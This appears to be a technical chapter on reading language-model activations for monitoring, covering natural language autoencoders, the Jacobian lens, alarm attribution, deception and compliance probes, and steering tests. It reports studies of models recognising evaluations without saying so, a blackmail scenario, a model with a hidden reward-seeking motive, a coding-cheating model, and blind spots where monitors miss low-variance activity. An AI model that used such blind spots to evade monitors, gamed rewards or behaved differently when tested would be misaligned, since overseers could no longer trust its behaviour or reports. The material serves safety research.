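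## Translating activation patterns into words

Most monitors report an alarm as a number. Suppose the squared Mahalanobis distance of the activations in a bank's chat assistant jumps from 4,000 to 5,000 mid-conversation. The operator knows that the activations are unusual, but the same jump could come from a customer writing in verse or an instruction hidden in an attached invoice. A probe can identify only properties that someone chose in advance, and someone still has to interpret the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

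In 2026 Anthropic published two methods that turn an activation vector directly into words. One produces a description in English, and the other a ranked list of single words.

### Describing a vector in English

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Like an SAE, it compresses an activation vector and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is an English text. It has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both made from copies of the model under study. They work as follows:

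1. Take one activation vector from a chosen layer and scale it to a standard length.
2. Put the vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The verbalizer reads this prompt and writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.
3. Give only that text to the reconstructor, a copy of the model cut off after the chosen layer.
4. Take the reconstructor's activations at its last token and apply a learned linear conversion to get an estimate of the original vector.

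The conversion is necessary because the reconstructor's own activations reflect reading a prompt that contains a description, not the state to be recovered (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

Training makes the estimate as close as possible to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot\mid\mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

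Here $\mathbf{h}$ is an activation vector, $z$ is a description that the verbalizer (AV) writes for it, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $\mathbf{h}$. The formula averages the squared error over many vectors and descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7.

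The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. It can't be trained by regression because it outputs words, which can't change slightly when its weights do.

The formula doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the two networks could in principle develop a private code. To avoid this, the researchers first trained both on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This initial training alone explained 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised the figure to 60–80%. A penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting far from its earlier way of writing. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. However, Opus 4.5's guesses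 about how models work may have shaped the explanations in ways nobody has measured.

The scaling in step 1 removes a vector's length, so the resulting description would not help an operator explain an alarm caused only by an unusually long vector.

### How accurate the descriptions are

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could tell in advance what an activation vector should contain. The explanations did better as training went on for all three Claude models they examined, but some of the gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached 83% after training on summaries, and further training raised it to 86%. The researchers also note that a language model given the original text would probably score high on all five tests.

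Shuffling the passages, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code.

The explanations contain many false statements, and further training didn't make them rarer. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Statements about a text's general theme were correct more often than names or supposed quotations. Statements that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read explanations for repeated themes. But they could check only statements about the input text, and these patterns may not hold for statements about what the model is computing.

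A good reconstruction is weak evidence of a good description. An explanation might identify a vector without describing what it represents, just as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's explanations could be used to pick the right activation vector out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors.

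The same paper argues that reading activations can be more informative than reading the transcript only where the activations contain information that the input doesn't. By that standard, an explanation that correctly identifies a text as Korean history doesn't help an operator who already has the text. Useful explanations describe something the model has inferred, planned or learned in training, and these are also the hardest to check.

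Alternatively, researchers can train a model, called an activation oracle, to answer specific questions about an activation vector, such as whether it comes from a medical conversation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some of these oracles, simply rewording a question changed their scores by up to 10 percentage points, and a question could lead an oracle to confidently invent an answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a way to keep the question from influencing how the vector is read. One network reconstructs the source text from the vector without access to the question, and a separate model then answers using only that reconstruction. This should make invented answers easier to trace, but a reconstruction of the input may reveal little about what the monitored model has added to it.

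### Recognising a test without saying so

Anthropic used NLAs while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One simulated scenario tests whether the model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who is about to have it replaced is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA explanation of its activations described the situation as constructed to manipulate the model.

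To measure how often this happened, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model check the explanation of each token for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test. They counted a transcript if at least one explanation showed such signs. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

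Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports a rate of 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% on conversations that users had agreed to share. Ten of the 16 evaluations had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never said it was being tested.

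Counting a transcript when any one of 50 explanations looks suspicious raises the multiple-comparisons problem again. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of a false sign, about 5% of transcripts would count by accident. The rate of under 1% on real conversations therefore suggests that false signs are rare, at least in ordinary use. Two of 50 internal coding sessions counted, and both were about designing evaluations.

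The researchers couldn't directly observe whether the model had recognised a test, so they changed conditions that should make recognition more or less likely. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, the rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several of the differences could be due to chance. They also computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a matching prompt that didn't. Adding this direction to the activations raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

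The steering result is the less convincing of the two. If researchers add a vector that represents "this is a test", a working verbalizer should mention a test, even if the model would never have produced that vector itself. The rewritten prompts avoid this problem, but a verbalizer that merely described an exam-like format would also mention tests less often after the rewrite. The researchers wrote their grading rules to exclude such descriptions. Some explanations also named SWE-bench, which is hard to explain by format alone.

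The explanations also clearly missed signs of test recognition in the blackmail scenario, where they indicated it less often than Opus 4.6's own reasoning did. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, but even tokens right next to a statement about being tested had explanations that didn't mention a test. An explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't recognised one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations with each other.

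### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Other findings from the audits were easier to confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it switched to Russian after a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They therefore suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

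In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. A separate method for estimating how much each SAE feature contributes to an output supported this. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy and hadn't planned to deceive.

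The researchers also checked an explanation by editing it. Opus 4.6 completes a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the explanation of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation, changed related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

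Anthropic has tested whether NLAs help someone who doesn't know what to look for. It had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, which was to do whatever the model expected its training's scoring system to favour, such as putting chocolate in recipes. An AI agent then had to discover the motive without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other tools for studying the model's internals. An NLA's descriptions also depended on where in the model it read activations. Just before the middle, they included terms related to the motive, but two-thirds of the way through they covered only individual habits.

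### When to use a translation

An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation vector, so explaining each token of a 1,000-token conversation at one layer would require generating about half a million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Functional attribution is also slow, and with either method it makes sense to have a monitor that uses little compute choose a few cases to explain.

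An operator may care more about what has changed in a vector than about everything it contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the trained model's and passed the difference to an NLA. For most of the models, the NLA's text revealed the word. They also found that an NLA usually doesn't need retraining to work on a lightly retrained version of its model, although reconstruction became noticeably worse for the largest model they tried. A monitor that measures distance from a trusted average also has a difference vector, and translating it might show what makes an input unusual. But a difference from an average of many texts is less controlled than a difference between two versions of one model, so the success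 with secret words may not carry over.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a method that requires less compute. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation vector makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later in the text.

It starts from a simple question: if one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ changed very slightly, how much would each number at the final layer change? The answers for all pairs of numbers form a table called a Jacobian matrix. The change can affect the current token $t$ and also any later token $t'$, because attention carries information forward. The researchers averaged these tables over token positions and over 1,000 prompts:

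$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\geq t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

To read a vector $\mathbf{h}_\ell$, they multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's own last step, which turns final-layer vectors into word probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

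$W_U$ gives each word in the vocabulary a score, "norm" rescales the vector, and "softmax" converts the scores to probabilities.

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, and the later layers on average swap them. At the final layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". If a middle layer contains (1, 2), multiplying by $J_\ell$ gives (2, 1). If we ignore the rescaling, the lens gives "spider" a probability of 73%. An older method, the logit lens, skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$ and would favour "ant". The logit lens works well near the end of a model, where the remaining layers change little, and less well earlier on.

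Averaging over many prompts makes the result a reading of what the model is poised to say. In any single prompt, a change might affect the output for reasons specific to that text. An effect that remains after averaging is one the vector tends to have wherever it occurs, even if the model doesn't say the word this time. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", although neither word appeared in the output.

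The lens needs only one matrix per layer, which researchers compute once for each model, so it takes far less compute to run than an NLA. But it can only identify concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the words relate. In roughly the first third of the model the lists are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they mainly contain predictions of the next word.

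### A small part of the variance

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, and there are more words than dimensions, so these directions can cover the whole residual stream. But only a few are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the vectors that can be made by adding a small number of J-lens directions, usually at most 25. To find a vector's J-space part, they look for the combination closest to it.

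This part never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance, after subtracting what an equal number of random directions would explain. For vectors that represent a single concept, the median share was 6–7%.

To test whether such a small part matters, researchers replaced one concept with another inside the model. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" at middle layers. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

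They then repeated such swaps using different parts of a concept's vector. In one test, the model had to name an item it had chosen, such as a sport, and a swap succeeded if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. In the other, the model had to answer two-step questions like the one about the spider, and a swap succeeded if the answer matching the new concept became the most likely one.

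| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Only the J-space part of the concept's vector | 59% | 61% |
| Only the rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 0% | 6% |

The last row is the most informative. Swapping the rest of the vector, which contains most of the variance, had some effect on the two-step questions. That effect largely disappeared when the researchers stopped the swap from altering the J-space at later layers, so the swap had mostly worked through the J-space.

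A small part of the variance can have such influence because the model's weights connect it to unusually many components. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that far more of the network's components read from and write to J-space directions than ordinary directions, about a hundred times as many in some places.

Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. The researchers also found that only some tasks were affected when they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. The model answered "French" when asked for the language and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language, but it kept writing in Spanish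 when asked to continue the passage.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-space to study how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests. In a version of the blackmail scenario, they removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Unspoken recognition of a test can therefore affect behaviour, though the model still did not attempt blackmail in 93% of runs with the directions removed.

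### What a monitor of large variances can miss

PCA's tendency to miss low-variance activity is more serious because the J-space, which accounts for little of the activations' variance, can determine a model's answer. Suppose a layer has a total variance of 100, of which 8 lies in the J-space. A monitor that keeps enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance could in principle discard all 8. It would probably lose only some of the J-space variance, since J-lens directions in the middle layers spread over most of the residual stream and some will overlap with the leading components.

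Plain distance from the average has a similar weakness. If a typical squared distance is 100 and the J-space part contributes 6, doubling that contribution raises the total only to 106, a change that normal variation would easily hide. The Mahalanobis distance can do better if the operator has enough examples to estimate the directions that normally vary little. Even an NLA has this problem to some extent, because its training rewards reducing squared error. An NLA that explains 70% of the variance leaves 30% unexplained, which is three times the J-space's largest share. The explanations evidently capture some of the J-space's contents, such as a planned rhyme, but the training objective doesn't ensure that they will.

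An operator can address this by adding J-lens readings to the monitor as separate measurements. Gurnee and colleagues tried a simple version on a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, they counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten words at the start of the response. These words were common in the cheating model and almost absent from the same model without that training. As with a probe, the operator has to know what to look for when choosing the words. "Fake" would presumably also appear when a customer asks about counterfeit handbags, so the operator would need to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic.

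Monitoring only the J-space would also be a mistake. To break lines in the right place, a model has to track how many characters it has written. The lens showed this count when the model had to state it, but not when the model was simply continuing a text. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour practised often enough might also occur without appearing in the J-space.

### Does the J-space summarise the model's state?

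The word "workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, responded to a draft of the paper in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* Their view of how much the J-space holds is relevant to monitoring. Around 25 directions are active at a time, but many of the corresponding words are near-synonyms or describe different aspects of one thing. They suggest that the J-space may best be understood as a single "state of mind" or context.

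Further analyses that Anthropic ran after their first draft largely support that reading. The model read lists of 80 words while the researchers checked which of them appeared among the lens's top 25. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read appeared at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't reached yet, so the lens was showing the category "animals" rather than a memory of the list. When the list moved on to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals.

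The 25 words tend to change together, so an operator should not treat them as independent readings. A sudden turnover in the list may be a good sign that the model's context has changed, but an ordinary change of subject would also cause one.

Even so, a single context is only part of the model's state. According to the commentary as well, routine processing takes place outside the J-space. This processing can diverge far from the J-space, as it did when the model kept writing Spanish after the swap. The J-space is better described as a summary of what the model can report and reason with at that moment.

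### Inserting a concept and asking about it

If a model can report part of its own state, an operator might be able to ask it whether anything is wrong. Researchers test this by adding the direction that represents a concept to the model's activations, then asking the model whether it notices anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, who found that models can sometimes name the inserted concept.

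Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test to study how models produce such reports. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. While the model read the question, they added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. The model named the inserted concept in most trials. It said "lightning" only where its answer called for the name of the thought, so the insertion hadn't just made it say the word at every opportunity.

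Reports depended on the J-space here too. Inserting only the J-space part of a concept's vector worked nearly as well as inserting the J-lens direction itself, while inserting the rest produced few reports, even at several times the strength. Switching off the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that most strongly copy J-space contents between tokens reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads didn't reduce it.

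An operator needs to know how often the model correctly reports an inserted concept, and also how often it reports a thought when nobody has inserted one. In the experiment, when the researchers started the model's answer with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", even though they had inserted nothing. Naming a concept after such a claim is different from noticing a change unprompted.

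Since real disturbances would be rare, even a false-alarm rate of 1% could produce far more false reports than correct ones.

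## Finding the cause of an alarm when many signals change at once

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chat assistant about a disputed card payment, and during the reply 20 of 32 layer scores rise, three probes cross their thresholds and the Jacobian lens shows a new list of words. These changes may all have one cause, since the layers share a residual stream. The same reading can also change for different reasons. For example, a probe for threats might respond to a blackmail attempt, a question about blackmail law or the plot of a thriller. An investigator has to work out which readings changed together, and then what caused the change.

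### Dividing up a joint score

If the alarm comes from a Mahalanobis distance, a natural first step is to calculate how much each measurement contributed to it. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method starts with every measurement at its average, where the distance is zero, then substitutes the actual readings one at a time and records how much each changes the squared distance. Because these amounts depend on the order of substitution, the method averages them over all possible orders.

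For the two layers whose scores have a correlation of 0.9, an input that scores (+2, −2) has a squared distance of 80. Whichever layer's score is included first adds 21, and the other then adds 59. Each layer goes first in half of the orders, so each is assigned the average, 40. The alarm can't be attributed to either layer alone, because it is the combination of their scores that is unusual.

With 32 layers there are over four billion sets of layers to consider, but the average reduces to a short formula:

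$$\phi_j = (x_j-\mu_j)\sum_k \omega_{jk}\,(x_k-\mu_k)$$

Here $\omega_{jk}$ is an entry of the inverse covariance matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$. *Robust covariance estimation and explainable outlier detection for matrix-valued data* (2024) describes the squared distance as a sum over pairs of measurements. The formula splits each pair's total equally between the two measurements, so the contributions add up to the squared distance.

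The other way is to divide the score by principal direction, since the squared distance is also a sum with one term per direction. For two layers, the directions are a shared rise and a difference. The two methods can give quite different answers:

| Scores | Squared distance | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Shared rise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+2, −2) | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| (+3, 0) | 47 | 47 | 0 | 2 | 45 |
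| (+3, +1) | 24 | 33 | −9 | 4 | 20 |

The middle row shows how the split by layer can mislead. Layer 1 gets the whole score because layer 2 is exactly at its average. Layer 1 may have risen when it shouldn't have, or the input may normally raise both layers and layer 2 failed to respond. The readings are the same in both cases, so no way of dividing the score can show which layer went wrong. The split by direction shows only that the layers differ more than usual, which is less specific but true in both cases. In the bottom row, layer 2 has a negative contribution because its small rise makes the large rise in layer 1 less surprising.

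Dividing a score among the measurements makes sense when each one means something individually, as layer scores and probes do. The individual numbers in a residual stream mostly don't, so it makes more sense to split the score by principal direction. Rotating the axes would change every number's contribution but not the distance or its split by principal direction. However, rescaling one of the measurements changes the principal directions. When several directions have nearly equal variance, a slightly different trusted set can also change them, so it's safer to add their contributions together.

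### From a signal to its cause

An investigator may trace the alarm to a direction that was active in an earlier experiment when the model deceived someone. The model may be deceiving someone now, or it may be writing a story about a con artist, which could activate the same direction.

The probability depends on how common each explanation is. In this invented example, an operator has 10,000 conversations:

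| Conversation | Number | Share with the direction active | Number with the direction active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model deceives the user | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| The model writes fiction about deception | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Anything else | 9,690 | 0.5% | 48 |

Of the 237 conversations in which the direction is active, only 9, or about 4%, involve deception. Fiction is twenty times as likely as deception to be the explanation. If the investigator can rule out fiction by reading the user's request, the probability of deception rises to 9 in 57, or about 16%.

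Several probes firing together may add little evidence if they all respond to the same conversations. In the example, the direction is active about 39 times as often in deceptive conversations as in the rest, so three independent probes of this quality would raise the probability of deception to about 98%. But if all three respond to the same 9 deceptive conversations and the same 180 stories, the probability would be 9 in 189, or under 5%, even if they never fired together on anything else. An operator should check how often the probes fire together on harmless conversations before counting three alarms as three pieces of evidence.

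Deception probes can fire on honest material that looks like deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two published probes on such material and found that they often fired on sarcasm, recitation and translation. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier results in which similar probes flagged fiction and role-play.

The way researchers train these probes may partly explain the false alarms. A common method trains the probe to distinguish between two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive, each followed by the same factual statement. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and each of the other three accounted for at most 3%. On one test of lying under pressure,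 training with the usual instructions gave an AUROC of 0.374, which means the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Using instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697. A probe's training examples are therefore a better guide to what it detects than its label.

Probes may still be able to detect more than the appearance of deception. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a better test. The researchers asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time, which they took as its belief. They then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different answer, and excluded responses that mentioned the hint's source. The transcript doesn't show whether the model believes its final answer, so a probe that succeeds must use something besides the words. According to the paper,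 its probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words.

### What compliance detectors respond to

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, an audit published in August 2026, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues similarly tested whether detectors that check cases against written rules use those rules. For example, if a rule says a company must delete personal data within 90 days, a detector should flag a company that kept data for 400 days. If the limit changes to 500 days, the detector should stop flagging that company.

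They built a difference-of-means probe from examples of compliant and non-compliant cases, mostly using Llama-3.2-1B, and refitted it after changing the text:

| Text given to the probe | Average AUROC over 20 subjects |
|---|---|
| Case with the correct rule | 0.952 |
| Case without a rule | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule taken from another case | 0.955 |
| Case with a rule from another subject | 0.955 |
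| Rule without a case | 0.563 |

Removing or replacing the rule made no significant difference in any subject. The examples may explain this, since a detector can ignore the rule without losing accuracy if the case description already reveals the answer. In four of seven public benchmarks, a simple word-counting classifier that ignored the rule or the case could do about as well as the probe or better.

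Sadhu and colleagues wrote 200 sets of examples in which the rule matters. Each set crosses two rules with two cases. In one set, the first rule lets a bank make simplified checks on dormant personal accounts below $1,000 and dormant institutional accounts below $5,000, and the second rule swaps these limits. One case involves a personal account holding $2,500, and the other an institutional account holding the same amount. Simplified checks on the personal account break only the first rule, and simplified checks on the institutional account break only the second. Each rule and each case therefore appears in one violation and one permitted check, so a detector has to combine the rule and the case to tell which checks are violations.

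On these sets the original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models, which is close to guessing. Several commercial-style "guard" models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, also scored close to guessing. Some of them are never given the rule, so their low scores are expected. Latent Policy Guard is given the rule but scored only 0.535. When the researchers replaced a violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct, this guard changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it correctly identified the relevant rule's position in the list more than 90% of the time.

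Llama-3.1-8B, used as a judge, scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single token and 0.849 when it could reason step by step. The second score comes from a sample of 40 sets, and the reasoning used more computation, so it mainly shows that the task is solvable. It also suggests that the probes failed because the model hadn't yet compared the balance with the limit, so its activations didn't contain the result. Probes trained directly on the new examples did find a weak signal in larger models, with a best AUROC of 0.670.

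The original probe depended on something closer to tone. A direction that separated good film reviews from bad ones scored 0.914 on the compliance cases, close to the probe's 0.952. Adding one compliant-sounding sentence to the end of a case made the probe miss 72.4% of the violations it had caught, while a misleading sentence at the start had almost no effect. The probe read the last token, so the latest wording affected it disproportionately. But the signal included more than surface features, since the AUROC was still 0.771 after the researchers removed what they could predict from wording, sentiment, length and variety of vocabulary.

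That figure should be compared with the scores of random directions. These scored about 0.71 on the original cases when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best layer for each direction, as they had for the probe. After the researchers removed the surface features, random directions scored 0.587. An investigator who has searched many layers for a direction that explains an alarm should run the same search with random directions.

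The results depended heavily on the reference examples. GradSafe is a detector that compares gradients (how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights) instead of activations. It scored 0.564 on compliance when it used its usual examples of unsafe requests, and 0.908 when it used 16 pairs of compliance examples. The probe also did poorly on the kind of data it wasn't fitted on. It averaged 0.552 on safety benchmarks when fitted only on compliance data, and 0.476 on compliance benchmarks when fitted only on safety data.

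The choice of examples made little difference within one kind of data. Ten randomly chosen pairs gave an average of 0.939, varying by about 0.014 between draws. Thresholds were less reliable. A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate on one compliance subject typically gave about 7% on another, but in the worst one in twenty combinations it gave more than 25%. An alarm on an unfamiliar subject may therefore just mean that the threshold was wrong for that subject.

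### Naming the parts of an activity

A detector with one broad label, such as "scam", leaves the investigator to work out what set it off. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, split activities into smaller parts that they call cognitive elements, and combine them with logical rules. Their vocabulary has 23 elements, including "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools". The method has four steps:

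1. Collect about 300 short texts for each element, and have the model revise each text while thinking about that element.
2. Record what the attention blocks add in a range of middle and later layers.
3. Train a small network on these recordings to estimate, for each token, how likely each element is to be present.
4. Mark every element that has appeared in the conversation, and raise an alarm if the marked elements satisfy a rule.

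The tax scam rule is "threaten AND taxation". The phishing rule requires the model to be creating content and also to be telling someone to click a link, telling someone to provide information, or dealing with personal information. When a rule fires, the operator can see which elements satisfied it and at which tokens. These details are a much better starting point than a single number when an alarm has several possible causes.

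Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on Mistral 7B with nine kinds of misuse, using harmless conversations on closely related subjects for comparison. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every kind, and its false-positive rate was at most 2%. A detector trained on whole categories of misuse had an average AUROC of 0.97 but flagged 35% of the harmless conversations related to phishing, while GAVEL flagged none of them. GAVEL also worked in Spanish and Mandarin, although its training texts were in English, and added less than 1% to the model's running time.

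These results are probably better than an operator would get. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts for the elements and the test conversations, so they may share habits of style that real scammers don't have. On ordinary conversations from two other collections, GAVEL flagged 0.8% of one and 8.8% of the other. The false-positive rates for racism and online shopping scams are both zero in the main results, but 9% and 14% in a separate comparison in the paper.

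The rules are also limited to a hand-made vocabulary of 23 elements, so a scam that uses none of them can't trigger a rule. Nor do the rules specify how their elements must relate. In the experiments, an element could appear anywhere in the conversation, so a user who asked about income tax and later wanted a threatening speech for a villain could trigger the tax-scam rule. The election rule requires only that the model create content and discuss electoral politics, which also describes a neutral guide to registering to vote. The test conversations contained few such coincidences, but a busy service would have many.

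Longer rules can miss more cases or raise more false alarms, depending on how they combine elements. If the network detects each element 95% of the time, independently, a rule that requires three elements catches 0.95³, or about 86%, of cases. If a rule accepts any of seven elements and each has a 1% chance of a false detection, that part of the rule is satisfied by accident almost 7% of the time. Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend starting from one concrete kind of misuse and defining only the few elements it needs. Overly broad elements bring back the false alarms, but the rules become unmanageable if the elements are too narrow. The researchers also provide a tool that writes elements and rules automatically, but someone must still describe the misuse first.

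### Changing activations to test a cause

Researchers can use signals' names and correlations to guess at causes, then test those guesses by intervening on the activations. Imagine a model that invents a fact and adopts a confident tone whenever it can't recall the real one. A probe for the tone will be good at detecting inventions. But if researchers remove the tone from the activations, the model will still invent facts, only less confidently. If they remove the representation of the failure to recall, the model may stop inventing facts, because that representation contributes to the behaviour and the tone only accompanies it.

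A test is most convincing when it checks a specific prediction. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "spider" for "ant" passed such a test, because general damage to the model was unlikely to produce the right number of legs for an ant. If an intervention merely makes the model worse, researchers need to compare it with an equally strong intervention along a random direction and check the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Gupta and colleagues argue that a claim about an internal mechanism needs causal evidence, because a probe can respond to features that merely accompany deception, such as a villainous character or high-stakes vocabulary.

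Failed interventions are harder to interpret. The direction may not be a cause, or the researchers may have changed the wrong layer, used the wrong strength, or left the same information intact elsewhere in the network.

### Detection without correction

Roy, Misra and colleagues encountered this difficulty in *Detection Without Correction* (April 2026). They trained probes to detect wrong answers to 500 trivia questions in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They then took the direction between the average activations for right and wrong answers and added it to the residual stream just before the model answered, using three positive and three negative strengths. If the direction controlled hallucination, this should have corrected some wrong answers, but it corrected none in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

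The probes weren't very good, with best AUROCs ranging from 0.583 to 0.726. In the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better detector. Unlike a measure based on the answer, the probe could give a warning before the model had written anything. However, the evidence that the signal was strongest at that point was significant in only two of the seven models.

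Roy and colleagues offer two explanations for the failed corrections. The direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or a change at one token and one layer may be too crude to control it. The outcome they measured is also a problem, because steering can't correct an answer if the model never learned the right one, and the smallest model answered only about one question in eight correctly. Steering could have replaced a guess with "I don't know", and the study would still have counted this as a failure.

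A result of exactly zero corrections is also a little suspicious. Roy and colleagues again got none when they sampled tokens randomly, though random sampling would probably make a few wrong answers right by luck, even without steering. The steering may have damaged the answers. The researchers don't report how often it changed an answer, or what steering in a random direction did, so the result is weak evidence that the probes had found something irrelevant.

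This is better evidence against assuming a probe can be used to repair a model than against using one for monitoring. An operator can still monitor with a probe that detects only a correlate of the state of interest, as long as the correlation holds on the operator's own traffic. Activation capping reduced harmful replies in the Assistant Axis experiments, but the aim there was to keep the model near behaviour it already had, which is a different task from supplying missing knowledge.

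### A procedure for investigating an alarm

1. **Check the reference.** Score the input again against trusted examples of the same kind of task, with a threshold set on that kind. GradSafe went from near guessing to an AUROC of 0.908 with a change of examples, so a poor match can make a detector's score almost meaningless.
2. **Divide the score both ways.** If one principal direction accounts for most of it, treat the affected layers as showing a single change. Don't blame the layer with the largest share, since the fault may lie in a layer that stayed at its average.
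3. **List the harmless explanations.** Estimate how common each one is and how often it sets off the same signals. In the invented example, fiction was a far more likely explanation than deception, and agreement between probes hardly changed that.
4. **Look at named evidence.** GAVEL's elements show which tokens satisfied a rule, and a natural language autoencoder may suggest an explanation nobody had listed. Read the conversation to see whether the elements are actually related.
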